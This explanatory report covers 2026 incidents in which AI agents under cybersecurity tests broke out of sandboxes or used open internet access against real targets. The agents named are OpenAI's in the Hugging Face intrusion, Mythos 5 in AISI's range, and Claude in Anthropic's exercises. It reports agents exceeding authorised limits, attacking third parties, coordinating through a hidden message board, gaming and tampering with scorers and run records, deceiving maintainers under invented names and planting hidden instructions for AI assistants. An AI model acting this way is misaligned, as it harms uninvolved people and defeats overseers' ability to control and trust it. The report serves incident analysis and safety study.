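# When AI agents act beyond their operators' control in isolated tests

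## What does it mean for an AI system to exceed its operators' control in a test?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to pass a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Within weeks, the developer Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed incidents from their own tests.

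Some observers see these events as an early form of a danger that AI researchers have long discussed, while others attribute them to badly built test environments. They disagree partly because people use words such as "escape" and "control" in several senses.

### Agents and runs

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software connects it to tools, such as a command line or a browser, and lets it work through many steps towards a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues, adds that agents do this with "little to no human oversight". The model reads its task and writes a command, the software runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. This loop continues until the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget. In *Quantifying Frontier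 LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave their agents just two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting the answer.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It is often the best evidence of why an agent took a particular step. The independent evaluator METR had about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought when it examined the July intrusion (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The chain of thought is an imperfect record, however, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can learn to obscure a plan to cheat.

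The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and sets its limits, whether a developer, an outside evaluator or a customer. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. One incident can involve several runs, so confusing the two distorts any estimate of how common the behaviour is. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents. These involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by Willison (2026). Runs can also happen at the same time, as in the tests that led to the intrusion, where OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that should have worked in isolation from one another.

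### What a capability test measures

Developers use capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, usually before they decide how to release it. ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the July events, is a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must turn that weakness into a working attack. To prove that the attack worked, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of arbitrary data inside the system under attack. A program called the scorer then checks whether the agent has passed.

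If a scorer checks only for the flag, an agent can earn a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. In an old example from OpenAI, an agent playing a boat-race game learned to circle round collecting the same targets and never finished the course. Test designers try to close such routes in advance, with mixed success. While Marchand and colleagues were building their test, models found four unplanned ways to the flag, two of which relied on default login details in an outer layer of the test system.

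In public use, safeguards restrain what a model does. They include classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions), system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and reviews of proposed actions. Evaluators often switch them off for capability tests because, if an agent fails a hacking task with a classifier running, they cannot know whether the model lacked the skill or the classifier blocked it. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it runs ExploitGym without its product classifiers to estimate the most a model could do, and then designs protections to match. Safeguards also sometimes fail. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still get past them by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, so evaluators need to know what the model could do without them. An agent in such a test therefore works with fewer restraints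 than the same model in a finished product.

Capability is what a model can do, while propensity is how often it does it under given conditions. The two need to be measured separately. The test that Marchand and colleagues devised measures capability by telling the agent outright to break out of its environment. In the original experiments, the strongest models succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks of moderate difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels. A later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, saturated the benchmark. These results establish that models can break out when asked, but they don't establish how often an agent would try to while working on something else. That requires studying propensity, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as "how often and why" AI systems use capabilities that undermine control. Propensity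 also depends on how the model is deployed. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the system prompt and supporting software of its public product, the models were much less likely to attack infrastructure.

### Sandboxes and the routes out of them

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep what an agent does from affecting anything outside it. It is typically a virtual computer in a data centre, with limits on which files the agent can open and which machines it can contact. Containment is a broader term for all the technical barriers that limit what an agent can reach, including the sandbox. Barriers can be nested. For example, Marchand and colleagues placed the sandbox under test inside a second one, so that an agent that broke out of the inner layer would still be in an isolated machine.

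Complete isolation gets in the way of useful work. An agent that writes or attacks software needs software packages (ready-made components that programmers use to build programs), which come from the internet. Some tasks also require browsing. Thousands of agents running at once need storage and other services, which they often share because sharing is cheaper and more convenient. To meet each of these needs, operators put something inside the barrier that also connects to systems outside it.

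An agent might run on a computer with no internet connection. A second computer on the same internal network stores software packages and can go online to download new ones. The agent is allowed to ask it for packages and nothing else. If the second computer fetches only packages, the agent stays offline. But if a flaw lets a carefully worded request make the second computer fetch any web page, the agent can reach the internet through it, even though the agent's own computer is still not directly connected.

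In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described an isolated environment in which agents could install packages only through an internal service that fetched and stored them. The service had a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix existed when the agents exploited it. An operator can check its systems for known flaws, but to stop agents that exploit a zero-day, it has to rely on further barriers behind the faulty one or on noticing in time.

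Shared services are another difficulty because they connect agents to each other as well as to the outside. METR found that the package service did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents in different sandboxes could notice one another while installing packages. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study that rebuilt part of the incident offline, recommends that builders keep shared services out of the sandbox altogether, since a rule against using them had failed.

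An agent can also escape a sandbox through a known kind of flaw. Marchand and colleagues found that leading models got out "comfortably" when the weakness was a common configuration mistake, of the kind found in developers' tools and hastily assembled tests.

### What an agent can reach and what it may do

An agent's reach depends on networks, passwords and software, but its operator decides what it is authorised to do. An agent that finds a stranger's password on a public web page can get into that stranger's account, but nobody has authorised it to do so. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between a system's access, meaning the channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) refers to "affordances" and permissions.

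What an agent is technically able to do can differ from what its operator has authorised. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, points out that a network connection does not show whether an agent is allowed to use it, and that a written statement of an agent's limits does not constrain a program until somebody turns it into enforceable rules. An out-of-bounds action is therefore any action the operator did not authorise, whether or not a technical barrier stood in the way. An agent can also break out of a sandbox and remain within bounds, as Marchand and colleagues' agents did, because breaking out was their assignment.

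It is not always clear whether an agent has exceeded its operators' control. AISI gave its agents internet access and, as Out-Law reports, had not "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing there. In such a case the limits have to come from the evident purpose of the task. A test of hacking skill hardly permits attacks on uninvolved parties, but an agent with no written prohibition must infer more than one given a clear rule.

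### Broken, missing and open barriers

The incidents of 2026 began in three different situations. In one, OpenAI had blocked its agents' access to the internet, and they used a zero-day vulnerability to gain it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

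AISI, by contrast, gave its agents access to the open internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes testing models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters also disabled. The agents did not need to break out of a restricted environment, but they used their access to take unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between access through misconfiguration and access by design.

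These situations provide different kinds of evidence. A broken barrier shows that a model can defeat a defence its operator trusted. A missing barrier doesn't test that skill, but it can show whether an agent recognises that it has reached a real system and whether it then stops. An open barrier provides the most direct evidence of propensity, because the agent's reach is settled from the start and only its conduct is in question. Most headlines used the word "escape", which fits the OpenAI case but describes the other two poorly.

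### Two senses of losing control

In a narrow sense, an operator loses control when it fails to foresee, prevent or promptly stop an agent's actions. Any one of these failures is enough. In a strong sense, an operator loses control when it cannot regain control.

Much of the writing doesn't choose between these senses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that many discussions never define control, and so never specify what is lost. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Their definition of losing control is close to the strong sense, because it requires that AI systems be operating outside anyone's control, with recovery "either extremely costly or impossible". The Singapore Consensus likewise requires that there be "no clear path" back. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*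 (2026) adopts the definition from Bengio and colleagues because it limits the term to catastrophic cases, and then plans separately for cases where control is very costly to regain and cases where it can't be regained.

Others use "loss of control" much more broadly. Stix and colleagues compared definitions from research, law and other industries. They cite a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal under which a system would qualify if it "operates beyond the scope intended" by its operators. In the car industry, they note, the term can refer to a vehicle leaving the driver's intended path, which the driver may well correct a second later. They propose a scale that runs from "deviation", which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and is hard to contain, to "strict" loss of control, which is as severe and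 permanent as human extinction.

AISI's incident met the narrow definition without coming close to the strong one. On 28 July the institute noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*. Its investigation then found that some agents had been acting outside the scope of the test for a sustained period. AISI had neither foreseen nor prevented those actions, so in the narrow sense it had lost control. It then ended the tests and quarantined the systems involved, and the agents could not stop it from doing so.

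### The argument and the engineering reply

The case for concern does not require an agent with hostile aims, or a person who gives it a malicious instruction. In outline it runs as follows:

1. A capable agent works persistently towards the goal it has, and tries other means when the obvious ones fail.
2. For some tasks, especially very hard or impossible ones, the means most likely to earn a passing score lie outside the operator's limits.
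3. Operators cannot foresee and block every such route, and more capable agents find more of the routes that remain.
4. No known method guarantees that an agent will keep to a limit that it is able to pass. A United Nations scientific panel took this view when it wrote, in a report that Rudaw covered, that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will not violate instructions.
5. Capable agents may therefore exceed their operators' limits even though nobody has told them to.

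Those who favour the engineering explanation reply that the incidents came from familiar faults in test design, such as a shared service with a path to the internet, a misconfigured network, or safeguards and monitoring that the operator had not switched on. They see the incidents as evidence of poor engineering rather than of AI systems escaping human control, and they think the remedy is to build, check and monitor test environments properly.

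## What happened when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face?

Both sides of this dispute rely heavily on the OpenAI case, which is the best documented of the 2026 incidents. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a dated table of events. METR published its findings the same day, after an investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Hugging Face had already reconstructed the attack from its own logs in July. These accounts match on most of the sequence but differ on what the agents were trying to achieve. All times below are in UTC.

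### The test and the two models

According to METR, ExploitGym's instructions allowed an agent to attack its target only through the weakness named in its task, and any other route would count as a failure. Some tasks appear to be impossible under these rules, because not every weakness allows a working attack. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model.

Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public but ran with reduced safeguards in this test. The other, which this report calls the internal research model, was an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to persist at tasks and work with other agents, gave only a small number of staff access to it, and did not intend to release it.

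METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model. One Sol agent repeated an attack that another agent had already worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face production machine. Other Sol agents copied rows from private datasets. OpenAI says the internal research model carried out the main chain of the intrusion, from the first foothold to the private code.

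### Notes in a shared package service

The package service that the agents later broke through was Artifactory, which is made by the software company JFrog and which OpenAI ran on its own network. Many agents shared one login to it. On 20 April, an agent wrote its own file to the service, the earliest such case in OpenAI's table.

The next steps came in training, before any ExploitGym run. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make the package service fetch them and failed, but the attempt left a file behind. Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and left a note in the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

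On 13 May other agents came across notes like this one and began adding their own. The shared login already allowed them to write files, so they did not have to break anything. OpenAI calls the result a message board. By 26 May agents had exploited a flaw in the package service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated training exercise acted on Hugging Face itself, through a web connection that OpenAI had given them. They found six users' access tokens, which work much like passwords, exposed on the public internet. They used the tokens to create a repository (a store for files) and then to set up a small program on Hugging Face's hosting service to relay their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July attack, which came more than six weeks later.

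### Three missed warnings

An OpenAI team noticed part of this around 26 May, when it saw an agent using the message board and several instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report does not mention any follow-up action.

The second warning was an automatic alert on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected something scanning the internal network. The day before, agents in an ExploitGym run had exploited a different flaw to become administrators of the package service and had created accounts for themselves. Responders traced the scanning to that run and worked out that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. For another week, the agents kept their access and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

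Late on 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the service down. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had administrator control, and opened a security incident. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and started a fresh copy without the old messages. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

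By then two groups inside OpenAI had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of it or its significance. They treated the problem as a compromised server. The repair closed the routes agents had used so far, but agents could still see traces of one another's activity in the rebuilt service, which was enough for them to start again. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

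### The board returns

The earliest runs METR examined began around 21:00 on 7 July, as OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About three hours later, agents had reached a public website through the rebuilt package service. On 8 July they found new places in the service to leave messages. OpenAI notes that the internal research model had been in training while the first message board and the first route to the internet were open.

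One agent created the main board late that evening. It had concluded that its task could not be done as set, and it asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were a small share of all those running, and many had tasks that appeared impossible.

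Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that the scorer would also check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its calculated flag, because its record now contained the evidence.

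METR later learned that OpenAI had no such check in place, so the calculated flag would have earned a pass. Most of what the agents did over the next four days was an attempt to get past this nonexistent check.

### How the agents divided the work

On the morning of 9 July, a second agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. It had a much larger budget left, so the founder sent it its notes and let it take over the research. The second agent became the board's main coordinator. METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it.

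The coordinator assigned agents to three lines of research. One group tried to replace the software under attack with a version that was easier to break. A second tried to alter the records of the agents' own runs, and a third tried to tamper with the scoring. Agents with smaller roles delegated parts of their assignments, and agents that shared a task formed teams.

The agents also developed rules for working together. Shared files had owners, an agent could declare a "hold" to stop others from changing something, and any agent could veto a proposal. They began using personal mailboxes once the main message list became too long to read comfortably. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who sent them.

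The rules worked better in some cases than in others. In one case, an agent found that a shared file was missing and its owner wasn't answering. It announced a countdown and put a copy back when nobody objected. The owner thanked it after returning. Another agent gave the rest of the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied.

Some experiments required an agent to give up its own chance of passing. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch the scorer run. Several agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board after the agents had stopped. A fault in such a program could ruin the agent's score, and the agent gained nothing if the program worked, so recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One of these experiments revealed the beginning of the command that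 starts the scorer, which no agent could have learned alone.

METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much the agents' coordination advanced their goals and how much it distracted from them. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. They also spent much effort predicting when their machines would restart, and their predictions were confident but wrong.

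### The intrusion

The agents' interest in Hugging Face began on 9 July, when the board's founder noticed that a restricted dataset on the site held records of another AI model attempting CyberGym. That test closely resembles ExploitGym and shares many of its tasks. The founder asked on the board whether anybody had a Hugging Face login.

Meanwhile, agents had broken into a computer on the open internet that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal to run CyberGym. It gave them a more convenient base for running programs and relaying requests. Modal told OpenAI that Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents also used previously leaked login details to store stolen material in an account on another platform, which OpenAI does not name.

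On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board. For the rest of the day agents mostly requested access to private datasets, and a few of these requests succeeded.

The same agent succeeded early the next morning. It uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return some of their own internal files when they processed it. These files included credentials for production, the live systems that serve Hugging Face's users. By 05:04 on 11 July, the credentials were on the message board.

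Hundreds of agents then dropped other work. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. Roughly 700 agents took part in all. Around 16:00 one of them ran its own commands on a production machine for the first time. That agent and a few others began to coordinate the rest, who specialised in different parts of the attack. In under 13 hours the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one.

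Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. METR found no sign that any of the eleven most important coordinators was still running by early that morning. It suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. Neither report suggests that anyone at OpenAI stopped them on purpose.

The remaining agents still did much of the damage. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and joined its private network. On 13 July they copied private source code, and one agent proposed a change to a private code repository with a harmless-looking description. The proposal triggered an automatic test that ran the agent's code, but the change never took effect. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the same day.

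### Scale and harm

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, based on the traces that the agents had left in its systems and elsewhere. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that the company recovered for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
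| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, removing traces |

The agents took 17,613 actions in total, 44% of them on a single day. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* dates the first action to 02:28 on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and the activity in its own infrastructure lasted about two and a half.

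According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 production workers, the server programs that process the datasets users upload. They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data.

The agents also took private data from at least one user. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners. OpenAI later reported that agents had downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account and had put private material in public repositories, including one archive that they had encrypted and split into parts.

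Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials across its systems and hire outside forensic specialists.

### Two companies, one attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without help from OpenAI, through a system that uses language models to sort through security signals. On 16 July, the company disclosed an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". It had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose model was behind it. It considered that the attacker might have used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

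Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines instead.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

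An alert about something else eventually led OpenAI to the answer. On 19 July, agents running a third model, also unreleased, found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to become administrators again, and agents then broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. By 19 July, its agents had been reaching the internet through the rebuilt service for more than eleven days.

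While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face said it had already revoked two of them during its own incident response. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the breach on 21 July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, at first praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Three days later, AI executives were pressing for details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way (Fortune, 2026). On 25 July Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for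 $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline before OpenAI released any comparable account. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had contributed to the timeline but added only a seven-point update to its own blog post. In that update, on 29 July, OpenAI said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, found eight flaws credited to OpenAI in JFrog's notes for a new version of Artifactory.

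Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the internal research model's family by 23 July. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI first explained the attack as a search for answers to ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reported on 21 July that the models had worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions. The August report gives the same explanation, describing the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online.

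METR instead concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could get a false solution past it. Many were already confident that their task had no solution. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model tagged 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in the records of other agents' attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

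These figures overlap heavily, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. They show that OpenAI's explanation leaves out the more common motive, though OpenAI may have been right about what many agents were looking for. The motive matters for judging the agents' conduct, because an agent that studies the scorer to deceive it is trying to defeat a check on its own behaviour, rather than avoiding work by looking up an answer.

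The attack brought the agents no closer to a passing score. They had been able to calculate their flags since the first night, but held off using them because they wrongly believed a check was in place. The coordinator also had agents look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the machines running their tests, but they found none.

The two reports are harder to reconcile on whether agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says that agents tried, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for a command. All were small and obvious tests, and METR found no case of an agent rewriting earlier parts of its record. But its evidence indicates that agents could alter at least one record that investigators later relied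 on. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document addresses the discrepancy.

The agents nearly always targeted the automated scorer or a security filter. METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about how to hide from people, although the misleading description on the proposed code change comes close to being an example.

### How METR investigated

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They could not query the internal research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

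The researchers obtained more transcripts with each visit, starting with about 80 that OpenAI had selected and soon reaching about 285. They traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that this set held only around 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and could match 99 of them to an agent in the larger set. Some transcripts still lacked part of the agent's activity, but the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large part of the work on the board.

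Reading the material was a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. Its summary of the disguised code change did not make clear that the agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The findings about the motives for the attack are more vulnerable to these problems than the counts of messages and agents, because they depend on the model's judgement of what other agents were thinking.

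OpenAI also set limits on the work. It agreed to seven questions and restricted the period to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May events and the 19 July break-in to its own systems. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in its report. It also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

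For the early warnings and the events of 19 July, the public has only the accounts of OpenAI and the advisers it hired. The evidence for the attack on Hugging Face is stronger because Hugging Face kept its own logs and analysed them with a model that OpenAI did not make. According to those logs, the agents' access ended on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read support that date.

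## Which other tests have gone beyond their limits?

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had been targeting outsiders. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, none of these had to break through a barrier to get online.

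### The UK institute's test

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, with one already in use. Seven models attempted challenges, such as finding a protected piece of data, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, and some of these targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 out-of-bounds actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

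AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The agents looked around the virtual machines they ran on, but none tried to escape from them or attack AISI's own systems. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

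In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words related to its challenge and found an unrelated public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model wrongly identified two developers unconnected to the test as legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records.

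The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that the intended victim will install. It proposed a change to the project that would add harmful code. The change needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, so the agent tried to persuade one. It researched the maintainers, emailed them under invented names and opened a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages.

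Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of this run, which lasted about 34 hours. A suspicious user tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. When someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then planned a supporting comment from its second account, timed so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", and thanked that account for its verification. The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A maintainer refused the change.

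Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts and materials it had created. Later agents found and used these. They needed only a public website, whereas OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages through a shared internal service.

The data transfers that alerted AISI's general security monitoring came from an agent using Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI had no system for watching what agents did during the test. It found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI concedes that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome.

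### What the run counts can support

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or about 3%. The other five models never did in their 44 combined runs. With so few runs, these rates are imprecise. If every run were an independent trial, a standard 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and about 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even those ranges are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Agents that found another agent's accounts and instructions could exceed their limits more easily than agents that didn't. The count of 19 actions is even less useful, since most of them were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

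AISI had also made mistakes in setting up the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. This may have raised the rate, but it cannot account for all of the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to succeed as intended. Mythos 5 clearly did this more than once under these conditions. The 122 runs on two networks cannot show how often it or any other model would do so on a different task or with its safeguards on.

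### Whether Mythos 5 took its targets for real people

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. At first, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that they were real. In November, its researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They replayed the run from the moment before the agent submitted its harmful code.

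A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long runs the software periodically replaces the record of the model's work with a summary. For the replay, the researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

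After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly ruled out attacking, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

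Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

The replays started when the agent was about to submit the code, so they do not show what it would have done if it had had the same evidence from the beginning. Operators would also normally set limits in the prompt rather than in a summary. Still, it is hard to explain the attack as a simple mistake about who was real, because correcting the mistake did not reliably stop the attack.

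### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a flag from a machine in a fictional scenario. Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, was the outside partner whose environments had the unintended internet connection. Anthropic had set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

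In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target in four runs, found the real company online and broke in. It took login credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and continued.

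In a different exercise, Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, a public registry for the Python programming language, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for money to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service instead. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that routinely test new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter that company's live database.

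The third model, an internal research prototype, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it found that the machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic initially presented this as a hopeful sign. But when its researchers later replayed the run from intermediate points, the model continued the attack in most replays, so they now think it may have stopped by luck.

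Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July and suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified all three incidents. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

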